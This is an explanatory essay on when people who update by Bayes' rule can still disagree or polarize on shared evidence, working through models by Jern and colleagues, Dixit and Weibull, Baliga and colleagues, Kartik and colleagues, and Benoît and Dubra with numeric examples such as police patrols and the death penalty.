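# When shared evidence leaves people disagreeing: rational belief polarization and the dispute over AI risk

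## How two people update on the same evidence

Belief polarization happens when two people with opposed opinions look at the same evidence and each grows more confident in their original opinion. In a milder case, lasting disagreement, both people take in the evidence and end up about as far apart as they were. Psychologists have often read polarization as a plain sign of bias, but other psychologists, along with economists and philosophers, have since worked out when people who follow the rules of probability exactly would also polarize. Their results bear on some persistent public disputes, including the one over whether advanced AI threatens human survival. In 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute had worried and sceptical forecasters exchange arguments on that question, and the two groups were still far apart at the end.

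*Persuasion in Parallel* (Coppock, 2019) describes an experiment in which the political scientist Alexander Coppock and two colleagues gave some people a newspaper opinion piece by Senator Rand Paul arguing for a flat income tax of 14.5%, while a control group read nothing. Everyone then rated a flat tax on a scale from 1 to 7. Among non-readers recruited online, Republicans and Democrats differed by more than a point, and in a second sample, of policy professionals, the gap was nearer 2.5 points. In both parties, readers were more favourable than non-readers by between half a point and a point. The article persuaded people in both parties, but a typical Democrat and Republican who had both read it disagreed about as much as a pair who had not.

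Nobody in that experiment need have reasoned badly. To see why, it helps to write down what reasoning well would involve.

### Bayes' rule in odds form

The Bayesian account treats a belief as a probability. The *prior* is the probability a person gives a claim before seeing a piece of evidence, and the *posterior* is the probability they give it afterwards. Bayes' rule connects the two, and it is easiest to use with odds, where a probability of 80% becomes odds of 4 to 1. For a claim H and evidence E:

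P(H|E) / P(not-H|E) = ( P(E|H) / P(E|not-H) ) × ( P(H) / P(not-H) )

The posterior odds equal the likelihood ratio times the prior odds. The *likelihood ratio* is how probable the evidence is if the claim is true, divided by how probable it is if the claim is false. A ratio above 1 raises belief in the claim, a ratio below 1 lowers it, and a ratio of 1 leaves it unchanged. Evidence is *diagnostic* when its ratio is far from 1. Weakly diagnostic evidence, with a ratio near 1, barely changes anyone's belief. For example, a ratio of 1.1 takes a person from 80% to about 81.5%.

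Suppose one person thinks a claim is 80% likely to be true and another thinks it is 20% likely. They then see evidence that both agree is three times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. The first person's odds go from 4 to 12, which is a probability of about 92%. The second person's go from 1/4 to 3/4, which is about 43%. Both have followed Bayes' rule exactly, but they still disagree about whether the claim is more likely true than false.

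Did the evidence bring them closer? In percentage points it did, since the gap fell from 60 to about 49. But the first person's odds were 16 times the second's before the evidence, and they are 16 times the second's after it. Logarithms make the reason plain, because they turn the multiplication in Bayes' rule into addition:

log posterior odds = log likelihood ratio + log prior odds

In base-2 log-odds, the two people start at +2 and −2, a gap of 4. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 3 adds about 1.58 to each, which puts them at 3.58 and −0.42, still 4 apart. Any evidence to which two people assign the same likelihood ratio shifts both by the same amount, so their *log-odds gap* never changes, however much of that evidence they share.

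The gap in percentage points can also grow. Kartik, Lee and Suen (2019), in *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games*, describe how this can happen with a test that is equally accurate whether the claim is true or false. One person starts at 50%, and the other starts below the test's error rate. If the test is right 75% of the time, a positive result has a likelihood ratio of 3. It moves someone at 50% to 75% and someone at 10% to 25%, so the gap grows from 40 points to 50.

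Whether shared evidence widens or narrows a gap in percentage points depends on where the two people are on the probability scale. A given log-odds gap is largest in percentage points when they are equally far either side of 50%. The 80% and 20% pair started in that position, so any shared evidence would shrink their gap. The evidence moved the 50% and 10% pair into that position, so their gap grew.

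Percentage points are closer to what matters for a bet or a policy, while log-odds show how strong the evidence would have to be to close the gap, so neither scale is the true measure of disagreement. Two people at 10% and 0.1% are less than 10 points apart, but the first person's odds are 111 times the second's. It would therefore take evidence with a likelihood ratio of 111 to bring the second person up to 10%. For the pair at 80% and 20%, a ratio of 16 would be enough.

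### Four outcomes that people confuse

*Convergence* means that the gap in percentage points shrinks, as it did for the pair at 80% and 20%. *Persistent disagreement* means only that two people still differ after seeing the evidence, whichever way each of them moved, so a pair can converge a little and still disagree persistently. In a *widening gap*, both people move the same way but the distance between them grows, as with the pair at 50% and 10%. In *polarization*, the two people move in opposite directions, away from each other.

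Jern, Chang and Kemp (2014), in *Belief polarization is not always irrational*, give a test that picks out opposite movement. For persons A and B, multiply the two changes in belief and look at the sign:

( P_A(H|E) − P_A(H) ) × ( P_B(H|E) − P_B(H) ) < 0

The product of the two changes in belief is negative only when one belief rises and the other falls, which is called *contrary updating*. It is positive when both rise or both fall. Polarization is contrary updating in which the two people move further apart. Contrary updating also includes cases where they move toward each other from opposite sides, the only cases that Jern and colleagues call "convergence".

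Two people can see the same evidence and move further apart even if neither makes a mistake. Nielsen and Stewart give an example in *Persistent Disagreement and Polarization in a Bayesian Setting*, in which two polling experts forecast an election. Candidates A and B belong to one party and C and D to the other, and each party's primary will send one candidate to the general election. The first expert gives A a 1/6 chance of winning the general election, B 1/4, C 1/3 and D 1/4. The second gives A 1/2, B 1/12, C 1/4 and D 1/6. The first expert therefore puts the chances of A and B's party at 42%, and the second puts them at 58%. A and C then win the primaries. The first expert thought A was the weakest of the four candidates and C the strongest, so he lowers the party's chances to 33%. The second thought A was the strongest, so he raises them to 67%.

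| Likelihood ratios | Higher belief | Lower belief | Gap in points | Higher odds ÷ lower odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 for both | 80% → 92% | 20% → 43% | 60 → 49 | 16 → 16 |
| 3 for both | 50% → 75% | 10% → 25% | 40 → 50 | 9 → 9 |
| 1.43 and 0.7 | 58% → 67% | 42% → 33% | 17 → 33 | 1.96 → 4 |

Only in the last row is the product of the two changes negative, and only there does the log-odds gap change. Nielsen and Stewart prove that evidence polarizes two people exactly when the likelihood ratio is above 1 for the person with the higher belief and below 1 for the person with the lower one. So two people who agree on the ratio cannot polarize. Their gap in percentage points may widen, but their beliefs always move in the same direction, and whoever started higher stays higher.

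The polling experts polarize while using an ordinary normative strategy, which corrects a view that was common in psychology. Jern and colleagues quote Ross and Anderson's 1982 remark, about a well-known study of opinions on the death penalty, that polarization stands "in contrast to any normative strategy imaginable". But the theorem does show that when correct reasoners polarize, they must disagree about what the evidence means as well as about the claim.

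### Background theories

Two sensible people can give the same evidence likelihood ratios on opposite sides of 1 if they have different background beliefs. Jern and colleagues illustrate this with a chess game that Smith and Jones have left unfinished in the faculty lounge. Alice and Bob glance at the board and agree that white is ahead, and they also agree about what good chess looks like. But Alice believes that Smith is playing white, so she concludes that Smith is the stronger player, while Bob believes that Smith is playing black and concludes that Jones is stronger.

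An assumption like that is part of a *background theory*, which is what a person takes for granted about how the world produced the evidence, and therefore about what the evidence means. Suppose the stronger player is ahead three-quarters of the time, and skill doesn't affect who plays white. For Alice, white's lead is then three times as likely if Smith is the stronger player than if Smith is the weaker one, a likelihood ratio of 3, while for Bob the ratio is 1/3. If both started out 50% confident that Smith is stronger, seeing the same board moves Alice to 75% and Bob to 25%.

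A third spectator with no idea who is playing white gets a ratio of exactly 1 and learns nothing about Smith and Jones. If Alice were only 90% sure that Smith had white, her ratio would be about 2.3. Diagnosticity therefore depends on both the evidence and the background theory. Two people who are each sure who has white, but disagree about it, will find the same board equally strong evidence for opposite conclusions.

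Alice and Bob can easily settle their disagreement by asking someone who knows who was playing white. Other background theories are much harder to check.

### What people can expect of their own future beliefs

Correct updating puts one more limit on polarization, and this one applies before the evidence arrives. Dorst, in *Polarization is Not (Standard) Bayesian*, illustrates it with a coin that is either fair or weighted to land heads 70% of the time. Someone who thinks the two equally likely is about to see one toss. They should give heads a 60% chance. If heads comes up, their belief that the coin is fair falls from 50% to 41.7%, and if tails comes up it rises to 62.5%. Weight each result by its chance and the average is

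0.6 × 41.7% + 0.4 × 62.5% = 50%

which is where they started. This holds for any evidence and any claim: the posterior a person expects, averaged over everything they might see, equals their prior. Mathematicians call it the martingale property. *The Principle of Redundant Reflection* (2025) works through a case in which the belief is a whole curve of possible values, and the same balance comes out automatically.

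A rational person can still sometimes guess which way their mind will change next. The coin-watcher is more likely than not to end up less confident that the coin is fair, but they cannot expect to be less confident *on average*, because the likelier change is also the smaller one. Eliezer Yudkowsky writes in *Conservation of Expected Evidence* that a strong chance of weak evidence one way has to balance a weak chance of strong evidence the other way. Forecasts with a deadline often behave like this. Someone who gives a war a 10% chance of starting by December will probably lower that figure a little every quiet week, and will raise it sharply if troops start to move.

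So anyone who can foresee their opinion shifting in one direction on average has broken the rule. Dorst's example is a student with no firm politics who is about to move to a liberal university and knows what that tends to do to people. Dorst's *Rational Polarization* adds that differences in background belief do not get around the problem. A background theory can explain why Alice and Bob moved apart when they saw the board. It cannot explain a person who knew beforehand which way the board would push them. (Dorst would sooner loosen the standard Bayesian rules than convict everyone who is in the student's position.)

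It can be rational, however, to expect someone else's belief to shift in a particular direction. Before the test result comes in, the pair are at 50% and 10%. A negative result would take them to 25% and about 4%. The first person thinks positive and negative results are equally likely, and so expects the second to end up at about 14% on average. The second gives a positive result only a 30% chance, and so expects the first to end up at 40% on average. Each therefore expects the other to move closer, shrinking the 40-point gap to 36 points by the first person's estimate and 30 by the second's. Kartik and colleagues prove that this holds for any yes-or-no question when both people agree on how the evidence is generated, and that both expect better evidence to shrink the gap further.

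Real people seem to share roughly these expectations. Agranov and Detkova (2026), in *How People Think Others Update Beliefs*, asked participants to predict how someone else's opinion on a factual statement would change after a signal of known accuracy. Participants expected no shift on average if the other person started with the same opinion as them. If the other person started with a different opinion, participants expected that person to move towards them, even on politically charged statements, but they expected hardly any more movement when the signal was more accurate.

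If both sides expect shared evidence to reduce their disagreement and it repeatedly fails to, they have reason to suspect that the evidence does little to distinguish between their views, or that they were wrong to think they agreed on what it meant.

### Two questions inside the word "rational"

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* describes moving from prior to posterior as setting the probability of every possibility the evidence rules out to zero, then scaling up the rest by a common factor until they sum to 1. One well-known argument for obeying the rules of probability is that people who break them will accept combinations of bets that are certain to lose money. Someone who is 75% confident of a claim and 30% confident of its opposite would pay $75 for a ticket that pays $100 if the claim is true and $30 for one that pays $100 if it is false, losing $5 either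 way. Philosophers have extended the argument to updating.

The updating rule doesn't determine whether a prior is reasonable, and most Bayesians who accept the rule disagree about that. Suppose a researcher has seen a hundred ravens, all of them black. Some coherent priors, meaning priors that obey the laws of probability, would make the researcher more confident that the next raven will be black, and others would make them less confident. Subjective Bayesians accept any coherent prior. Objective Bayesians require more, usually that people spread their confidence evenly over the possibilities unless they have a reason not to, a principle that critics have long attacked.

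When used without qualification, then, "rational" is best reserved for correct updating, and criticism of someone's starting point needs a separate argument. The pair who began at 80% and 20% updated flawlessly and finished 49 points apart. A subjective Bayesian would fault neither of them, provided their other beliefs were coherent, while an objective Bayesian would ask where the 80% and the 20% came from. The same distinction applies to background theories, since Alice's belief about who was playing white is also a prior. Her confidence in Smith is well founded if she had a good reason for that belief. If she simply assumed it, she still updated correctly, but nobody else has any reason to share her assumption.

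## Mathematical results when only one question is in dispute

Many public disputes are about an amount, such as how high a tax should be or how many troops to send. People can differ in more ways in how they react to evidence on such a question than on a yes-or-no claim. When a government policy fails, some citizens often call for reversing it, while others want to continue it in a stronger form. In *Political polarization*, the economists Dixit and Weibull (2007) use this wider range of possible reactions to argue that both groups may be following Bayes' rule.

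### One failed policy, two lessons

In the model, a policy is already in force, and an unknown state of the world determines what policy would have been best. Citizens have different priors about the state, but they agree on how likely each outcome is in each state. Then they all see the same outcome. If the policy fails, it was probably far from the best one, but it could have missed in either direction. Dixit and Weibull write of a "natural bimodality of preferences", meaning that the favoured policies cluster around two separate points.

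For example, suppose a city has put extra police patrols into a district. The state is −1 if the patrols do harm and the city should withdraw them, 0 if their number is about right, and 1 if the district needs many more. Ruth leans towards withdrawal and Sam towards expansion. Both accept that the policy has an 80% chance of failing if there are too many or too few patrols, and a 20% chance if the number is about right. Crime stays high, so the policy has failed.

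| | State −1 (withdraw) | State 0 (keep) | State 1 (expand) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of failure | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.8 | |
| Ruth before | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 | −0.40 |
| Ruth after | 0.71 | 0.14 | 0.14 | −0.57 |
| Sam before | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Sam after | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.71 | 0.57 |

Multiplying each of Ruth's priors by the chance of failure in that state gives 0.40, 0.08 and 0.08. Dividing these by their sum, 0.56, gives her new beliefs, shown in the second row. After the same failure, her average has fallen from −0.40 to about −0.57, while Sam's has risen from 0.40 to about 0.57.

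But neither of them learned from the failure which direction the mistake was in. Ruth thought withdrawal five times as likely to be right as expansion before the policy failed, and she still does. She and Sam both learned that the middle option was probably wrong. Bayes' rule divides the probability that option lost between the two extremes in proportion to what each person already believed about them, so most of Ruth's went to withdrawal and most of Sam's went to expansion.

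### When a whole set of beliefs shifts

Ruth's average has moved away from Sam's, but her probability for state 1 has risen from 0.10 to 0.14. She now thinks it more likely than before that Sam is right about the patrols.

Economists have a stricter test for whether beliefs about an amount have gone up or down. One set of beliefs *first-order stochastically dominates* another if, for every level, it gives at least as high a probability to the amount being at or above that level. By this test, Ruth's beliefs in the table shifted down only if neither her probability for "0 or above" nor her probability for "1" rose. Her probability for "0 or above" fell from 0.50 to 0.29, but her probability for "1" rose, so her beliefs spread out towards both ends without shifting down as a whole. Sam's beliefs changed in the mirror image of Ruth's, so they also spread out, without shifting up as a whole.

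Dixit and Weibull define polarization by this stricter test. One person's beliefs must start out higher than the other's in the sense of stochastic dominance, the higher beliefs must then shift up as a whole, and the lower ones must shift down as a whole. They also identified a common condition under which it cannot happen, the *monotone likelihood ratio property*. The outcomes have this property if they can be ranked from low to high so that, for any two of them, the higher one becomes relatively more likely as the state rises. In symbols, for any outcomes s′ > s and states ω′ > ω:

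P(s′|ω′) / P(s|ω′) ≥ P(s′|ω) / P(s|ω)

For example, the hotter a patient is, the more likely a thermometer reading of 39 degrees is relative to a reading of 37.

When the only outcomes are success and failure, the property requires the chance of failure to move in only one direction as the state rises. If failure were more likely when the district needed more patrols, a failure would push both Ruth and Sam towards expansion.

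In the textbook case with more possible outcomes, people whose priors are bell curves make a measurement of the state whose noise is also a bell curve. Each person's new average falls between their old average and the measurement. Ruth could move down only if the measurement were below her average, and Sam could move up only if it were above his. Sam's average is higher than Ruth's, so no measurement can move Ruth down and Sam up. A measurement between the two averages would move them towards each other.

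The patrols example lacks the property because the chance of failure is high at both ends of the range and low in the middle. This pattern is likely whenever people can see that something went wrong but not in which direction.

### Why whole distributions cannot polarize

Baliga, Hanany and Klibanoff (2013) prove in *Polarization and Ambiguity* that, when two people use Bayes' rule, no single piece of public evidence can shift one person's whole distribution down and the other's up. The result applies to any question whose possible answers form a finite list from low to high, provided both people rule out the same answers in advance and agree on how likely the evidence is under each remaining answer. It holds even when the monotone likelihood ratio property fails.

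The proof starts from the fact that a state becomes more probable to someone exactly when the evidence is more likely in that state than that person expected overall. (Ruth expected failure with probability 0.56, so after a failure, any state in which failure has a probability of 0.8 becomes more probable to her.) For Ruth's whole distribution to shift down, her probability for the lowest state must not fall and her probability for the highest must not rise, so the evidence must be at least as likely in the lowest state as in the highest. For Sam's distribution to shift up, the evidence must be at least as likely in the highest state as in the lowest. Since they agree about these likelihoods, both conditions can hold only if the evidence is exactly as likely in the lowest and highest states as each of them expected overall. In that case, neither person's probability for either state changes.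 The same argument then applies to each remaining state in turn, from the bottom up, so none of their probabilities change.

Baliga and colleagues point out that the examples Dixit and Weibull had offered as polarization do not meet Dixit and Weibull's own definition. In those examples, the means or the medians of two people's beliefs move apart, but their whole distributions do not. Danenberg (2026), in *Bayesian Polarization*, agrees with this reading, and adds that Dixit and Weibull also sketched examples in which the state can take any value in a continuous range. The theorem does not cover those, so the question is still open there. (Danenberg also proves that Bayesians can diverge on several linked questions at once.)

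The criticism is correct, but most of the political explanation still holds. If a citizen wants the policy that minimizes the expected squared error, the best choice is the average of the citizen's beliefs. Ruth's and Sam's averages have moved apart, so they would vote further apart than before. The theorem does rule out the stronger claim that people who agree about the evidence could each become more confident of their own side at every level. After the failure, Ruth and Sam both think it more likely than before that the city should withdraw the patrols, and also more likely that it should expand them. A pollster who asked only for their preferred number of patrols would miss this.

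### Polarization through ambiguity aversion

In Baliga and colleagues' own explanation of polarization, two people who agree completely about the evidence do polarize, but they do not update by Bayes' rule.

The model starts from *ambiguity aversion*, a dislike of not knowing the probabilities. For example, many people would rather bet on an urn with 50 red and 50 black balls than on one with an unknown mix. In the model, a person predicts whether a quantity is 0 or 1, can name any number from 0 to 1, and loses the square of the error. A prediction of 1/2 loses 1/4 whatever the truth is, so the unknown probabilities do not matter. A prediction of 1 loses nothing if the quantity is 1, and loses 1 if it is 0. Someone who dislikes ambiguity will therefore hedge by shifting their predictions to even out the losses.

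Before seeing any evidence, the person plans a prediction for each signal that might arrive, such as 3/4 after a high signal, 1/2 after a medium one and 1/4 after a low one. How much they want to hedge then depends on the losses they expect across all three signals. Once the medium signal arrives, the possible losses after the other two no longer matter, so their wish to hedge changes. If they applied Bayes' rule, they might now want to abandon the plan. Baliga and colleagues assume that people stick to their plans, and that their beliefs after each signal are whatever makes the planned prediction still look best. Economists call this *dynamic consistency*. It leads back to Bayes' rule for a person who doesn't mind ambiguity, but not for one who is ambiguity-averse.

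Suppose the low, medium and high signals have probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 if the quantity is 0, and 0.1, 0.4 and 0.5 if it is 1. The medium signal is equally likely either way, so its likelihood ratio is 1 and a Bayesian would ignore it. Now suppose two people have the same ambiguity aversion, with a coefficient of 1 in the model. Someone who starts out 20% confident that the quantity is 1 falls to about 17% on seeing the medium signal, and someone who starts at 80% rises to about 83%. In general, the medium signal raises the confidence of anyone who starts above 50% and lowers that of anyone who starts below it. High and low signals each still move everyone in the same direction, so only intermediate evidence can polarize.

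The two people can start with the same prior. If both start at 50%, and one privately sees a low signal while the other sees a high one, they will be on opposite sides of the line when the medium signal arrives. Baliga and colleagues had in mind an experiment that Darley and Gross published in 1983. One group of participants heard that a child came from a rich background, and another heard that the child came from a poor one. Both groups watched the same film of the child getting some test questions right and others wrong. The first group then rated the child's ability higher than before, and the second group rated it lower.

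Whether this counts as rational polarization depends on the standard of rationality. The plan is the best one as the person judges it when they make it, and Baliga and colleagues argue that any other way of updating would do worse by that measure. But it fails the test of correct updating, which is that a Bayesian's expected posterior always equals their prior. The person who starts at 20% would expect to end up at about 24%, averaging over the three signals. The medium signal also changes the beliefs of people who agree that it is irrelevant to the question. The model more strongly supports the claim that a sensible attitude to unknown probabilities can produce polarization than the claim that evidence can justify it.

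### What each side expects of the other

When two people disagree on a yes-or-no question but agree on what the evidence means, each expects the evidence to favour their own prior and so bring the other person closer to it. Kartik and colleagues call this result "information validates the prior".

Consider again the two people who put the claim's probability at 10% and 50%. The first person expects a test that is right 75% of the time to move the second to 40% on average. With a test that is right 90% of the time, that average falls to about 24%, and with a perfect test it falls to 10%, the first person's own prior. The first person thinks the claim is probably false, so a perfect test will, in their view, probably show the second person that it is false.

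The proof rests on the fixed log-odds gap. The second person's odds stay nine times the first's, so if the first person's posterior is p, the second person's must be

9p / (1 − p + 9p)

Plotted against p, this curve rises steeply at first and then flattens. A better test spreads the first person's possible posteriors further apart, towards 0 and 1, without changing their average. Because the curve flattens, the upward moves add less to the second person's belief than the downward moves take away, so that belief falls on average. Here one test is "better" than another, in the sense defined by the statistician David Blackwell, if you could reproduce the worse test by randomly scrambling the results of the better one.

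Agranov and Detkova's participants did not expect better evidence to have much more effect, mainly because they thought other people would react similarly to strong and weak evidence. They expected others to under-react to evidence more than they themselves did, and more than others actually did, especially on political statements. People who make this mistake have less reason to show an opponent good evidence.

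For questions with more than two possible answers, Kartik and colleagues need extra conditions. The evidence must have the monotone likelihood ratio property, and the two priors must be ordered so that the ratio of one person's probability to the other's never falls as the state rises. They show that the result can fail without these conditions, and it does fail in the patrols example. A failed trial would raise Sam's average from 0.40 to 0.57, and a success would lower it to 0.18. Ruth gives failure a 56% chance, so she expects no change in Sam's average. A citizen who is slightly more opposed to the patrols, with priors of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, gives failure a 62% chance and expects Sam's average to rise to about 0.42. She therefore expects the trial to move Sam further from her on average, even though they agree on what each result would mean.

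### What this leaves for yes-or-no questions

These complications cannot arise when a question has only two possible answers. There is no middle option to lose probability, and a single number describes a person's whole distribution, so two people's averages diverge exactly when their distributions do. Two Bayesians can therefore polarize only if they disagree about what the evidence means, as the polling experts did. Baliga and colleagues call such disagreement "a common, if unsurprising, source of polarization".

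It can be easy to miss, however, because many yes-or-no questions contain finer questions. Suppose the right number of patrols could be far below the current number, slightly below, slightly above or far above. Ruth assigns these possibilities 0.5, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.1, and Sam assigns them 0.1, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.5. They agree that the policy has an 80% chance of failing if the current number is far off and a 20% chance if it is slightly off. A reporter asks them only whether the city has too many patrols. Before the policy fails, Ruth is 60% confident that it does and Sam is 40% confident. Afterward, Ruth's confidence rises to 75% and Sam's falls to 25%.

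Ruth and Sam have polarized on the reporter's question, and the theorem still holds. Ruth's probability for "far above" has risen from 0.10 to 0.14, so her whole distribution hasn't shifted down. But on the reporter's question, they disagree about what a failure means. Ruth thinks that if there are too many patrols, there are probably far too many, and that if there are too few, the shortfall is probably small. For her, failure is therefore twice as likely if there are too many patrols as if there are too few, which is a likelihood ratio of 2. Sam believes the reverse, so his ratio is 1/2.

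So people can agree about every detailed possibility and still disagree about the question they are arguing over. The size of the policy's error is a second unknown, alongside its direction. Here the size only makes the disputed question more detailed, but the second unknown could also be a separate matter, such as whether the crime figures are reliable. Researchers often use diagrams called Bayesian networks to show how such unknowns are related.

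## Mathematical models with a second unknown

A Bayesian network is a diagram showing which unknowns a person thinks affect which others. Each unknown is a circle, and an arrow from one circle to another means the first unknown affects how likely each value of the second is. A circle with no arrows pointing to it is a *root*, and the person gives it a prior. Every other circle has a table of its probabilities for each combination of values of the unknowns pointing to it. The priors and tables determine the probability of every combination of the unknowns' values. When the person observes one of the unknowns, Bayes' rule gives their new beliefs about all the others.

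A small network can represent the unfinished chess game. One root is whether Smith is the stronger player, and another, the second unknown, is whether Smith is playing white. Both have arrows to the position on the board. Alice and Bob agree about the arrows and the probability table, and differ only in their prior that Smith is playing white.

In all of Jern and colleagues' models, two people must agree on the arrows and on every table, and may differ only in their priors for the roots. If they could also disagree about the tables, opposite conclusions would be unsurprising.

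### Which networks allow contrary updating

Jern and colleagues consider all seven networks that connect the disputed hypothesis H, the data D and the second unknown V with no arrow leaving D. They exclude arrows from D because the data are the end of the process.

| Arrows | Meaning | Contrary updating |
|---|---|---|
| H → D, H → V | H affects both D and V | Never |
| V → H → D | V affects D only through H | Never |
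| H → V → D | H affects D only through V | Never |
| H → V → D, H → D | H affects D directly and through V | Never |
| H → D ← V | H and V separately affect D | Possible |
| V → H, V → D | V affects both H and D | Possible if V has three or more values |
| V → H, V → D, H → D | V affects H, and both affect D | Possible |

Jern and colleagues group the first four rows with the plain network H → D as Family 1, in which every path from a root to the data passes through the hypothesis. The last three rows belong to Family 2, in which at least one path from a root to the data bypasses the hypothesis.

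To prove that Family 1 cannot produce contrary updating, they add one more circle, β, which acts as a switch. Set to A, it gives every root person A's priors, and set to B, it gives them person B's. Person A's likelihood ratio is then

P(D|H, β=A) / P(D|not-H, β=A)

In Family 1, the switch that sets whose priors are in use can affect the data only through H. Once we know whether H is true, we learn nothing more about the data from knowing whose priors are in use. So β drops out of the formula, and both people have the same likelihood ratio, P(D|H) / P(D|not-H), and must move in the same direction. In Family 2, the switch can also affect the data through V, so β stays in the formula and the two people's ratios can fall on opposite sides of 1.

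The argument works for networks of any size. Jern and colleagues conjecture that, with suitable tables, every network it doesn't rule out can produce contrary updating, except those in which the data have no bearing on the hypothesis. The number of values V can take also matters. If V is a yes-or-no question that affects both H and D, two people who agree on the tables must move the same way on V, and therefore on H, since H depends only on V.

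A Family 1 network does not allow opponents to move towards each other or apart on mixed evidence, and a Family 2 network that allows one of these movements also allows the other. The networks therefore do not support the view, often held by psychologists, that it can be rational for opponents to move towards each other on such evidence but never to move apart.

### Two studies of the death penalty

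Jern and colleagues apply the network H → D ← V to a well-known experiment by Lord, Ross and Lepper, in which supporters and opponents of the death penalty moved further apart after reading one study for deterrence and one against. H is whether the death penalty deters crime, V is whether the expert consensus is that it does, and D is the findings of the two studies.

The two people in the model are again called Alice and Bob. Alice is 80% confident that the death penalty deters crime, but thinks there is only a 20% chance that most experts agree with her. Bob gives deterrence 20%, and he thinks there is an 80% chance that most experts believe in it. Both therefore expect to be out of step with the experts. They also suspect researchers of bias, and share this table for the chance that a study supports deterrence:

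| | Experts reject deterrence | Experts accept deterrence |
|---|---|---|
| It does not deter | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| It deters | 0.5 | 0.9 |

Studies usually reach the right conclusion when the experts are right, but they are equally likely to be right or wrong when the experts are wrong, because the experts' bias then counteracts the facts.

Alice and Bob now read one study on each side. If the experts are right, the chance of that pair of results is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. If the experts are wrong, it is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The next table shows each person's prior for each of the four possible situations, multiplied by the chance of the results in that situation.

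| Situation | Chance of the results | Alice's prior | Alice's product | Bob's prior | Bob's product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deters, experts accept it | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.0144 | 0.16 | 0.0144 |
| Deters, experts reject it | 0.25 | 0.64 | 0.1600 | 0.04 | 0.0100 |
| Does not deter, experts accept it | 0.25 | 0.04 | 0.0100 | 0.64 | 0.1600 |
| Does not deter, experts reject it | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.0144 | 0.16 | 0.0144 |
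| Total | | 1 | 0.1988 | 1 | 0.1988 |

The first two rows are the situations in which the death penalty deters crime, so the new beliefs are

Alice: (0.0144 + 0.1600) / 0.1988 ≈ 0.88

Bob: (0.0144 + 0.0100) / 0.1988 ≈ 0.12

Alice's confidence that the death penalty deters crime has risen from 80% to 88%, while Bob's has fallen from 20% to 12%. Mixed results are more likely when the experts are wrong, so both raise their confidence that the experts are wrong from 68% to about 86%. But Alice thinks the experts reject deterrence and Bob thinks they accept it, so doubting the experts makes Alice more confident in deterrence and Bob less confident.

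Alice and Bob polarize only when they see both studies. Either study alone would move both of them in the direction of its finding. The study supporting deterrence would take Alice to 93% and Bob to 33%, and the opposing study would take them to 67% and 7%.

The result also depends on Alice and Bob each thinking that the experts disagree with them. If Alice were still 80% confident of deterrence but thought there was an 80% chance that the experts agreed with her, the mixed results would lower her confidence to 69%. Someone who thinks the experts agree with them therefore cannot use this model to defend growing more confident.

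### How often random networks polarize

The death penalty example might depend on the particular numbers Jern and colleagues chose. To check, they simulated the three Family 2 networks with random numbers. In each trial, two simulated people shared one randomly drawn set of probability tables, had their own random priors, and saw the same observation. They ran 20,000 trials per condition, drawing probabilities either evenly between 0 and 1 or mostly near 0 and 1. In the network where V affects H and D separately, V had four possible values.

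| Network | Mostly near 0 or 1 | Drawn evenly |
|---|---|---|
| H → D ← V | 4.8% | 9.1% |
| V → H, V → D | 11.7% | 10.0% |
| V → H, V → D, H → D | 6.4% | 8.0% |

The percentages are the share of trials in which the higher belief rose and the lower one fell. In *Bayesian Belief Polarization*, an earlier version of the work, Jern, Chang and Kemp prove that it is exactly as common for the higher belief to fall and the lower one to rise.

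So people who reason correctly can move apart without a finely tuned set of beliefs. But the simulated rates of 5% to 12% are not estimates of how often real disputes polarize rationally. The simulations left out Family 1, where the rate is zero, and nobody knows how many real questions belong there. They also counted any change of more than a thousandth of a percentage point, and included pairs who already leaned the same way. Most importantly, they generated beliefs at random, and people's beliefs about questions like the death penalty are not random. Lasting disputes may be those in which a second unknown matters most, which would make the real rate higher, or they may owe more to bias. Jern and colleagues suggest collecting the networks behind many everyday problems and checking how often those produce polarization, which would be much better evidence.

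### When a whole population polarizes

Polarization in a single pair doesn't explain why supporters and opponents as groups would move apart. If opinions on the death penalty were unrelated to opinions about experts, as many pairs would move together as apart, and the public as a whole would not polarize. To explain group polarization, we need to know why people who believe a claim also tend to hold the background belief that makes new evidence look favourable to it. Many psychologists have answered that people choose whichever background belief protects their opinion. *Apparent Bias* (Benoît and Dubra, 2019) shows that unbiased people can end up with the same pattern because of the evidence they saw earlier.

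Benoît and Dubra's main example is also about the death penalty. The second unknown, which they call an "ancillary matter", is why some places adopt it. One possibility is that places adopt it because murder is rising, in which case murder would go up in 80% of them if the death penalty had no effect and in 72% if it deterred murder. The other possibility is that they adopt it for unrelated political reasons, in which case the figures are 10% and 9%.

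A study finds that murder rose in one of two places that adopted the death penalty and fell in the other. If places adopt it because murder is rising, the likelihood ratio for deterrence is (0.72 × 0.28) / (0.8 × 0.2) = 1.26, because a fall against an upward trend suggests deterrence. If they adopt it for political reasons, the ratio is (0.09 × 0.91) / (0.1 × 0.9) = 0.91, because murder should have fallen in nearly all of them anyway. Benoît and Dubra call such evidence *equivocal* because it supports the claim under one answer to the second unknown and counts against it under the other.

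Now take two people, Nora and Omar, who both start at 50% on deterrence. Nora thinks there is a 17.1% chance that places adopt the death penalty because murder is rising, and Omar thinks there is a 1.3% chance. After the first study, Nora is at 50.1% and Omar at 47.9%. A second study of two other places then gives the same mixed result, and Nora rises to 53.0% while Omar falls to 46.2%. (Mixed results are more than twice as likely if rising murder is the reason, so the first study had already raised Nora's belief in that explanation to about 30%.)

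The rest of the population splits the same way. Everyone whose confidence in deterrence is above 48.5% after the first study becomes more confident after the second, and everyone below becomes less confident. The first study divided people by their views on why places adopt the death penalty, and the second widened that division.

In a contrasting example, people's earlier evidence about a claim had nothing to do with the second unknown. Two groups start at 67% and two at 33%, and at each level the two groups lean opposite ways on the second unknown. Benoît and Dubra allow the groups to differ in size. After some equivocal evidence, the groups at 67% move to 71% and 61%, and the groups at 33% move to 38% and 29%. Some pairs of people, one from a high group and one from a low group, polarize, but people with high beliefs are no more likely to rise than people with low ones.

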